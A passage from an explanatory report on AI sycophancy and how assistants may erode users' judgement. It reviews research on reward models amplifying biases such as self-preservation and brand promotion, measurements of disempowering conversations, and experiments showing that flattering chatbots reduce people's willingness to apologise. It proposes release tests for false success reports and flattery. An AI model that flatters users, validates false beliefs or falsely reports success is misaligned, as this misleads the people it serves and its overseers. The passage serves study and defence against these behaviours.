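$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

In one version of the experiment, $p$ was 45.4%, so the formula gives 91% for the best of four. The measured figure was 82%, rising to 97% for the best of sixteen. Nine other biases, including brand promotion, sexism and self-preservation, showed similar increases. When biased answers were only slightly better, selecting the best of sixteen still raised their share from 11% to 33%. When biased and unbiased answers were equally good, the share of biased answers didn't rise.

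Testing a reward model alone can miss a bias that optimising for its scores would increase. Hahm and colleagues gave four reward models from other developers pairs of answers with similar content, and all four preferred the answers without "AI". But when the researchers used these reward models to select among answers from a model biased towards mentioning AI, the share that mentioned AI still rose, because those answers were better in other ways.

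They also proposed a method for detecting the problem, but it had a false positive rate of 56%. The remedies they tried either failed to reduce the bias or lost much of the improvement in quality. "Tampering" is a strong word for this, since the model need not intend to influence its training. The researchers deliberately created the link between bias and quality, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training.

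For Marta's assistant, the risk is that the drafting model writes better plans when it also writes pep talks. Users who like the plans would then reward the pep talks too. The developers can check for this by comparing the quality of drafts with and without pep talks. They can weaken the link between plan quality and pep talks by collecting ratings for the same plan with a pep talk and without one.

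### What the release test should contain

Marta's developers can start by deliberately producing a bad assistant that they never release. They would train a copy on simulated users who reward reassurance, for longer than they intend to train the real one. If the copy learns to tell those users that late filing hardly matters, the objective rewards exploitation. The developers can then run every planned release test on both the copy and the original. If a test gives similar results for both, it should not count as evidence of safety. The standard sycophancy tests would have failed this check in both sets of experiments with simulated users.

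Developers should also vary the share of reassurance-seeking users, for example 0%, 10%, 25% and 50%. If the assistant endorses harmful delays more often as the share rises, the mix of users is affecting its advice to everyone. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers audit and report this mix, as they would a reward function.

To detect targeting, the developers need to compare users whose situations are identical except for one cue. Suppose the assistant recommends a harmful delay to 5% of ordinary users and 30% of those who seem easy to reassure. About 35 conversations with each kind of user give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If easily reassured users make up 2% of the population, the overall rate rises only from 5% to 5.5%, and detecting that rise would take about 31,000 conversations with each version of the assistant. The cues should come from the training data and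 include some that seem irrelevant, since the chatbot in the earlier experiment learned to use a favourite colour as a cue.

The assistant's memory needs its own test, because an assistant that passes with an empty memory may fail once it has a year of Marta's history. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages in which a user makes a doubtful claim, and labelled in advance how well founded each claim was. Across 14 models, putting the user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Adding another person's conversation also raised it, but adding a long analytical text slightly lowered it, so the length of the added text doesn't explain the effect.

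The developers should decide what would block a release before they see any results. Reasonable starting rules for Marta's assistant would be:

| Test | Comparison | Result that blocks release |
|---|---|---|
| Known costs | Delays that lead to a fine and delays that do no harm | The assistant endorses more costly delays than the previous version did |
| Request for honesty | The same cases, with the user asking to hear about mistakes | Costly delays are still endorsed more often than before training |
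| Matched users | The same task, with one detail about the user changed | A clear difference in advice that the task doesn't justify |
| Memory | The same request with an empty profile, a real one and unrelated text | The real profile increases agreement with bad plans |
| Hidden actions | What the assistant reports and what the calendar log shows | Any false report of success |

For the last test, no false reports in 300 attempts would rule out a rate above about 1%, with 95% confidence. The developers should run all the tests on the final version, because changes that are safe separately may not be safe together. If they filter the training data with an AI judge, they should use a different judge for the tests and also have people read a sample of conversations, because the same judge could miss the same problems in both the data and the tests.

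Once a version passes, volunteers can try it for several weeks, long enough for missed deadlines and fines to appear. A trial with 1,000 people would include only about 20 from a group that makes up 2% of users, so average ratings would barely reflect their experience. Reviewers should read the most highly rated conversations as well as the complaints, because successful flattery produces high ratings. At least one reviewer should have the authority to stop the release based on what they read. The developers should also practise restoring the previous version, since some failures will appear only after release.

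## Measuring what happens to users' judgement and agency

Suppose Marta's assistant passes its release tests and she uses it for a year. By the end, she rates most weeks 8 or 9 and no longer plans her own evenings. She may have handed over a chore she doesn't miss or stopped noticing when a plan is bad for her. Her ratings can't show which, because they depend on the judgement that may have changed.

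Users can give low ratings to an assistant that corrects them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on machine-learning problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. One participant brought a mistaken theory to the less sycophantic chatbot, which replied that the real problem was overfitting (memorising examples instead of learning the general pattern). The participant still didn't believe this at the end and gave the chatbot a low mark for reliability. Most participants didn't notice how sycophancy affected the answers. Five of the 24 saw slight differences but attributed them to things like formatting or tone.

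### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

To find out whether people keep control, developers need a definition of losing control that doesn't depend on satisfaction. Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions don't match those values. The table shows how each condition applies to the earlier forest example and to Marta's tax return.

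| What goes wrong | Forest example | Marta's tax return |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate beliefs | Mistaking the forest for scrubland | She thinks late filing costs nothing |
| Inauthentic value judgements | Giving in to pressure over nature and economic need | After months of reassurance, she says that being on time doesn't matter to her, though it does |
| Actions at odds with values | Submitting a comment that misstates one's view | She sends the tax office an excuse that she finds dishonest |

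Sharma and colleagues define values as principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing wants. They think people have to discover these for themselves, so an assistant that replaced Marta's values with better ones would still disempower her. Their definition of disempowerment concerns what happens to a person in a given situation, whereas the empowerment that an assistant can be trained to increase measures how much a person's actions affect the future.

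A conversation rarely shows someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk of disempowerment that a conversation creates. They compared this with a visit to a doctor, who controls the patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about their own health. This creates potential for disempowerment, but the patient is not actually disempowered if the doctor acts in what the patient considers their own best interest.

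The ratings for each kind of potential ran from none to severe. For beliefs, an assistant that fails to correct a wrong statistic counts as mild, and one that confirms a delusion counts as severe. For value judgements, a user who occasionally asks for the assistant's opinion counts as mild, and one who systematically leaves moral questions to it counts as severe.

### What 1.5 million conversations showed

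Sharma and colleagues applied these ratings to 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest. To protect users' privacy, the researchers saw only summaries of groups of similar conversations.

Severe potential for distortion was most common for beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations. The severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but still above one in 10,000. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000.

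The risk was concentrated in personal topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% for health and for society and culture. The rate was under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. An overall average would not show this difference, so Marta's developers should measure conversations about family, health and money separately from those about dentist appointments.

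Assistants most often distorted users' beliefs by validating what the users already suspected, and in most of these conversations the potential for harm grew as the user built on each confirmation. Outright invention was rare. Assistants most often distorted users' actions by writing complete scripts, such as romantic messages with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Users generally asked for this help and accepted it.

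The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, a user appeared to have acted against their own values. Some users sent partners or relatives messages the assistant had drafted and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret and continued to believe them. The true rates are probably higher, because users who regret a message later may not return to the conversation to say so.

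These are estimates of rare events, so small errors matter. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, and 500 of those would be mistakes if the classifier wrongly labelled one conversation in 3,000 as severe. In the researchers' checks, more than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but one level is the difference between moderate and severe. They describe the results as a broad picture, not a precise count. The results also cover only Claude and single conversations, so they can't show what happens to one person over a year.

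### Why the rate may have risen

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer and fell towards the end of the period.

The increase followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over several months, so the new models alone can't explain it. A shift towards personal topics can't explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback.

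Better models could also raise the share of rated conversations that are concerning without causing any additional harm. Suppose that 5 of every 100 rated conversations are concerning and 40 are complaints about simple failures. If a better model removes those failures and the complaints stop, 5 of the remaining 60 rated conversations are concerning, and the rate rises from 5% to 8.3%. Developers who track such a rate should therefore randomly sample all conversations rather than rely on the ones users choose to rate.

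### Approval and the preference model

In the same feedback, users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to rated conversations overall. This was true for beliefs, value judgements and actions, and was consistent across topics.

When conversations showed signs of actual harm, users' ratings depended on whether they had noticed it. Users still rated conversations above average when they had adopted a false belief. They gave ratings well below average when they had made a judgement or taken an action against their own values, and they often expressed regret in these conversations. A rating therefore can't reveal a false belief that the user still holds.

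This evidence is observational. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer to the same message. People who talk about their troubles may give higher ratings whatever the reply. Still, if users found such conversations unpleasant, the ratings should have been lower.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether this liking would carry over to an assistant through a preference model. They generated 3,600 conversations designed to elicit disempowering answers and kept the 360 that did so most reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 32 answers to each, and a preference model of about the same size, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, was used to choose among them. For comparison, the researchers used an artificial preference model that always avoided disempowering answers and another that always picked them.

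The rate of disempowering answers did not change substantially as the standard preference model chose from more candidates. This is better than raw approval ratings would suggest, but it gives users little protection. If half of the candidates for a request are disempowering, a preference model that always ranks them below the others will almost never select one from 32 candidates, while a model that doesn't distinguish between the two kinds will select a disempowering answer half the time.

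The prompts were deliberately difficult and don't represent ordinary use. The model that judged the answers was also inconsistent and sometimes treated identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best".

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest how a preference model could learn to favour agreement too strongly from raters' reasonable choices. If most claims in a dataset are well founded, raters are right to prefer answers that support them, but the model may learn to reward agreement with the user more generally. Developers can reduce this risk by adding more cases to the dataset where the user is wrong.

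### What agreement does to people's judgement

Unlike conversation records, experiments can show whether agreeable answers change people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the largest set, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 leading models with people and found that, on average, the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often. When a Reddit forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, the models took that person's side 51% of the time. They endorsed descriptions of harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, 47% of the time.

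These models are no longer current, but the behaviour has lasted longer than some of them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 in conversations with participants on 30 tasks, and found that the two models, taken together, leaned towards agreement and flattery.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how the sycophantic version changed people's answers on seven-point scales, compared with the disapproving version.

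| Outcome | Imagined conflict (first experiment) | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Moral trust in the chatbot | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

Participants with imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. One possible reason is that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

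The last three rows matter most for anyone who optimises a preference model. The answers that made people less willing to apologise also scored higher on quality, trust and return use, which developers would normally treat as signs of success. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't significantly reduce its effect on their judgement. A warmer, more human tone made no significant difference to that effect.

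The experiments compared approving replies with disapproving ones and had no neutral version, partly because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. Disapproval may therefore have caused some of the difference by making people more willing to apologise. In the live chats, the chatbot heard only one side, so some participants may have been in the right. The researchers also asked people what they intended to do immediately after one conversation, and did not measure whether they apologised.

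Other experiments suggest that people enjoy agreement more than they benefit from it. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes a study by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, another challenged them, and the third was a popular model with its ordinary settings. People liked and enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

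Hall and Hart reasonably take the longer messages as a sign of greater mental effort, but effort isn't the same as better judgement. Someone may write more because they are defending a bad decision. A stronger test would measure whether people's final decisions were better by some outside standard.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and chose one to continue with. Just over half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic chatbot, while the rest chose one of the other two. Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to report that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to report that their choice gave the most useful advice.

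A chatbot's agreement also affects opinions outside personal conflicts. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* summarises three experiments on politics, in which sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the opposite. Becoming less certain isn't necessarily an improvement, since some of the original opinions may have been correct.

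Users can recognise sycophancy if developers ask about it directly. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' research called sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots objective at the same rate (Stanford University, 2026). But participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) clearly distinguished highly sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones when they answered specific questions about how a chatbot had behaved. In conversations about moral questions, the highly sycophantic chatbots scored 4.36 for uncritical agreement and the less sycophantic ones scored 2.39. Marta's developers would therefore learn more by asking whether the assistant ever questioned her plans than by asking whether it was fair.

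Developers can also change an assistant's default behaviour. Lee cites a Georgia Tech simulation in which an instruction not to simply agree cut the number of answers that went along with delusions by 73.8%. It is less clear whether users would keep such a setting. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a research group that doubts that the case against sycophancy is complete and is testing how people respond to different amounts of it.

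### Whether a perfectly helpful system would still deplete agency

Suppose developers removed the flattery, and an assistant was truthful and did exactly what Marta intended. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that people could still lose control of their lives. They are mainly concerned with superhumanly intelligent AI. They regard agency as the capacity to predict the effects of one's actions and to change the world by acting.

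They start from the claim that intentions have causes, whereas most proposals for safe AI treat what a person wants as fixed. Like Stuart Russell, they argue that a system can satisfy people's wants by changing those wants, and they expect optimisation to lead to this eventually because it becomes the simplest solution.

They also argue that nothing in human biology or psychology reliably protects people from this. People can feel in control when they are not, so Marta could feel that she was choosing freely while the assistant increasingly determined her choices. Finally, they hold that human well-being requires agency. They conclude that AI systems should evaluate people's future agency separately from everything else the systems optimise, and that developers should penalise the loss of agency.

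Their simulations use temporal-difference learning, in which an agent adjusts its estimate of an option's value after each experience. In its simplest form, the rule is

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha(r - Q),$$

where $Q$ is the estimate, $r$ is the reward received and $\alpha$ sets how fast the estimate changes. Mitelut and colleagues found that even a truthful system that never coerces anyone can amplify random biases and reduce people's agency.

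Suppose, for example, that Marta would enjoy painting and choir equally, at 7 points each. The assistant starts with an estimate of 5 for both, uses $\alpha = 0.5$, and happens to suggest painting first. She enjoys it, and the estimate for painting rises to 6. That is now higher than the estimate for choir, so the assistant keeps suggesting painting, and the estimate rises to 6.5, then 6.75, and so on towards 7. The estimate for choir stays at 5, and the assistant never suggests it. Every suggestion is honest and Marta enjoys every evening, but a chance first choice has removed choir as an option. Occasionally suggesting something else would fix this particular problem.

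In other simulations, where the system could affect people's values directly, their goals changed drastically even when the system's influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences. Mitelut and colleagues suggest, as a possible remedy, a fixed limit on how much an AI system may influence values, similar to the budget for preference change in *Constructive Alignment*.

A small influence can have a large effect if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose other influences push one of Marta's interests up or down at random each week, with a standard deviation of 1, while the assistant always pushes it up by 0.1. After $n$ weeks, the random pushes have typically moved it by about $\sqrt{n}$, and the assistant has moved it by $0.1n$. The two are equal after 100 weeks, and after 400 weeks the assistant's effect is twice as large (40 against 20). If the assistant's weekly push is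 only 0.01, the two are equal after 10,000 weeks, or about 190 years.

This calculation assumes that nothing pulls Marta back towards her old interests. If 5% of any change fades each week, the assistant's pushes of 0.1 never move her by more than 2 points in total, while ordinary influences still produce swings of about 3.2. Whether small influences add up therefore depends on how quickly people return to their earlier preferences. Developers would have to measure this because a simulation can't determine it. For example, they could check whether users' standards recover after a month without the assistant.

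Predicting a person's choices reduces their control only if someone uses the prediction to restrict or steer what they do. Marta's sister can predict that Marta will order coffee without reducing Marta's control over what she orders. Mitelut and colleagues confuse prediction with control when they suggest that a system could be said to pre-empt a person's agency if it predicts their choices well enough, perhaps with more than 30% accuracy.

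### Delegation as a free choice

The most serious reply to Mitelut and colleagues is that handing over decisions can be a free and sensible choice. A person who hires an accountant makes fewer decisions about tax and has more time for decisions they care about. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, sense what matters to them or act on their values. For example, someone who has satellite navigation isn't disempowered by no longer being able to navigate by the stars.

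Mitelut and colleagues anticipate the related objection that a system truly serving people's intentions would preserve their agency, because people want to keep it. They reply that agency must be a separate and primary goal, since intentions can change. Their reply is convincing for a system that serves whatever Marta wants at the moment, because she may stop wanting control, but less so for one that serves her true utility, meaning everything that matters to her. If control matters to her, taking it away would lower that utility, so the system would avoid it. If control doesn't matter to her, critics have to explain why she should keep it.

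The system may be wrong about a user's true utility, and she can correct it if she can still judge for herself. She may also come to care about something new, and she can't act on it if she has lost the means. These are good reasons to protect her ability to take decisions back, but they don't justify making her take every decision herself.

The proposed remedy could itself lead AI systems to override people's choices. Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems, rather than people, will increasingly have to judge whether people are losing agency. If an assistant refused to plan Marta's week because doing her own planning is good for her, it would overrule a choice she is entitled to make. It would be better for the assistant to show her what she has handed over and let her decide.

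### Telling chosen reliance from lost judgement

Usage records can't distinguish users who still check an assistant's suggestions from those who have stopped. Suppose that 5% of the suggestions are bad. One user accepts 94% of the good suggestions and 20% of the bad ones, while another accepts 90% of both. Both users accept about 90% overall, but only the first is still checking.

Sharma and colleagues' four warning signs are more informative, though none is harm in itself: the user treats the assistant as an authority, is strongly attached to it emotionally, has difficulty functioning without it, or is in a vulnerable state. As each became more severe, the risk of disempowerment and the signs of actual harm mostly rose too. But a person may have good reasons to treat an adviser as an authority, so developers need to measure users' judgement itself.

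| Measure | Chosen reliance | Lost judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless errors planted in the plan | Marta rejects most of them | She accepts them about as often as good suggestions |
| Questions about the facts, such as the size of the fine | Her answers are right, or she knows where to look | Her answers are wrong and she is confident |
| Her priorities, written down before she sees the plan | They match the plans she approves | The plans contradict them and she can't explain why |
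| A list of decisions the assistant made for her, with the results | She is happy to go on delegating them | Many of them surprise her, and she wants some back |
| A week without the assistant | Planning takes longer, but she knows what matters | She can't tell which tasks are important |

Planted errors are the most direct test of whether users still check the assistant's suggestions. For example, the assistant might suggest that a user do paperwork on the evening of her daughter's birthday, with the software set to do nothing if she accepts. Users should agree to such tests in advance, and the developers should reveal each error soon afterwards. If 30% of new users accept a planted error, the developers need about 360 new and 360 long-term users to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% among the long-term users. A random half of users should keep the plain calendar planner throughout,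 because people who stay with the assistant for a year may have been less careful from the start.

No single row of the table is enough evidence. Marta might do badly in the week without the assistant only because she has forgotten where the planner keeps her deadlines. She might approve the list of decisions because the assistant has persuaded her they were good, so someone other than the assistant should write the list and include the decisions' downsides.

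Benchmarks such as HumanAgencyBench, published in 2025, measure how often an assistant's behaviour supports human agency. They are quick to run, and developers can use them before every release. But they can't show what happens to users, who may ignore an assistant's invitations to think for themselves. Training against such a benchmark would also turn it into a proxy, and the assistant might learn to add "but you know best" to every instruction, a phrase that misled the judge in Sharma and colleagues' experiment.

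### Studies that follow people over time

Judgement may change slowly, so studying a single conversation captures only part of the effect. The longest trials of everyday chatbot use have mostly lasted weeks. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues, in which the type of chatbot use people were assigned had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but they may have used it more because they were already lonely.

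*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers first asked participants whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, then randomly assigned them to personal, impersonal or open topics, and to text or one of two kinds of voice. According to the paper's full title, the support "shifts preferences even when it is not" chosen. This matters for delegation because it suggests that people's preferences can shift without their choosing to rely on the system. The design closely resembles that of Fang and colleagues, so the two papers may not be independent evidence.

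Sharma and colleagues cite two further randomised trials of sustained use. Neither found lasting benefits to psychological health or well-being, although people in one trial readily followed the AI's personal advice. The eight-week experiment on covert persuasion found a small effect on political opinions.

These trials mostly measured feelings, dependence or opinions. To learn whether people can still recognise bad advice, researchers would need to combine a long trial with tests such as planted errors. Sharma and colleagues also call for interviews and for studies that follow the same person across many conversations, since a bad decision can put someone in a situation that leads to another bad decision.

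Marta's developers could begin such a study at launch. They would randomly assign new users to the assistant or the calendar planner for a year, and test both groups at the start, after six months and at the end. Everyone would then plan two weeks by hand before choosing which system to keep. If the assistant's users plan more slowly but catch as many errors as the planner's users, they have probably delegated a chore. If they catch fewer errors and are just as satisfied, the developers should change the assistant despite its good ratings.
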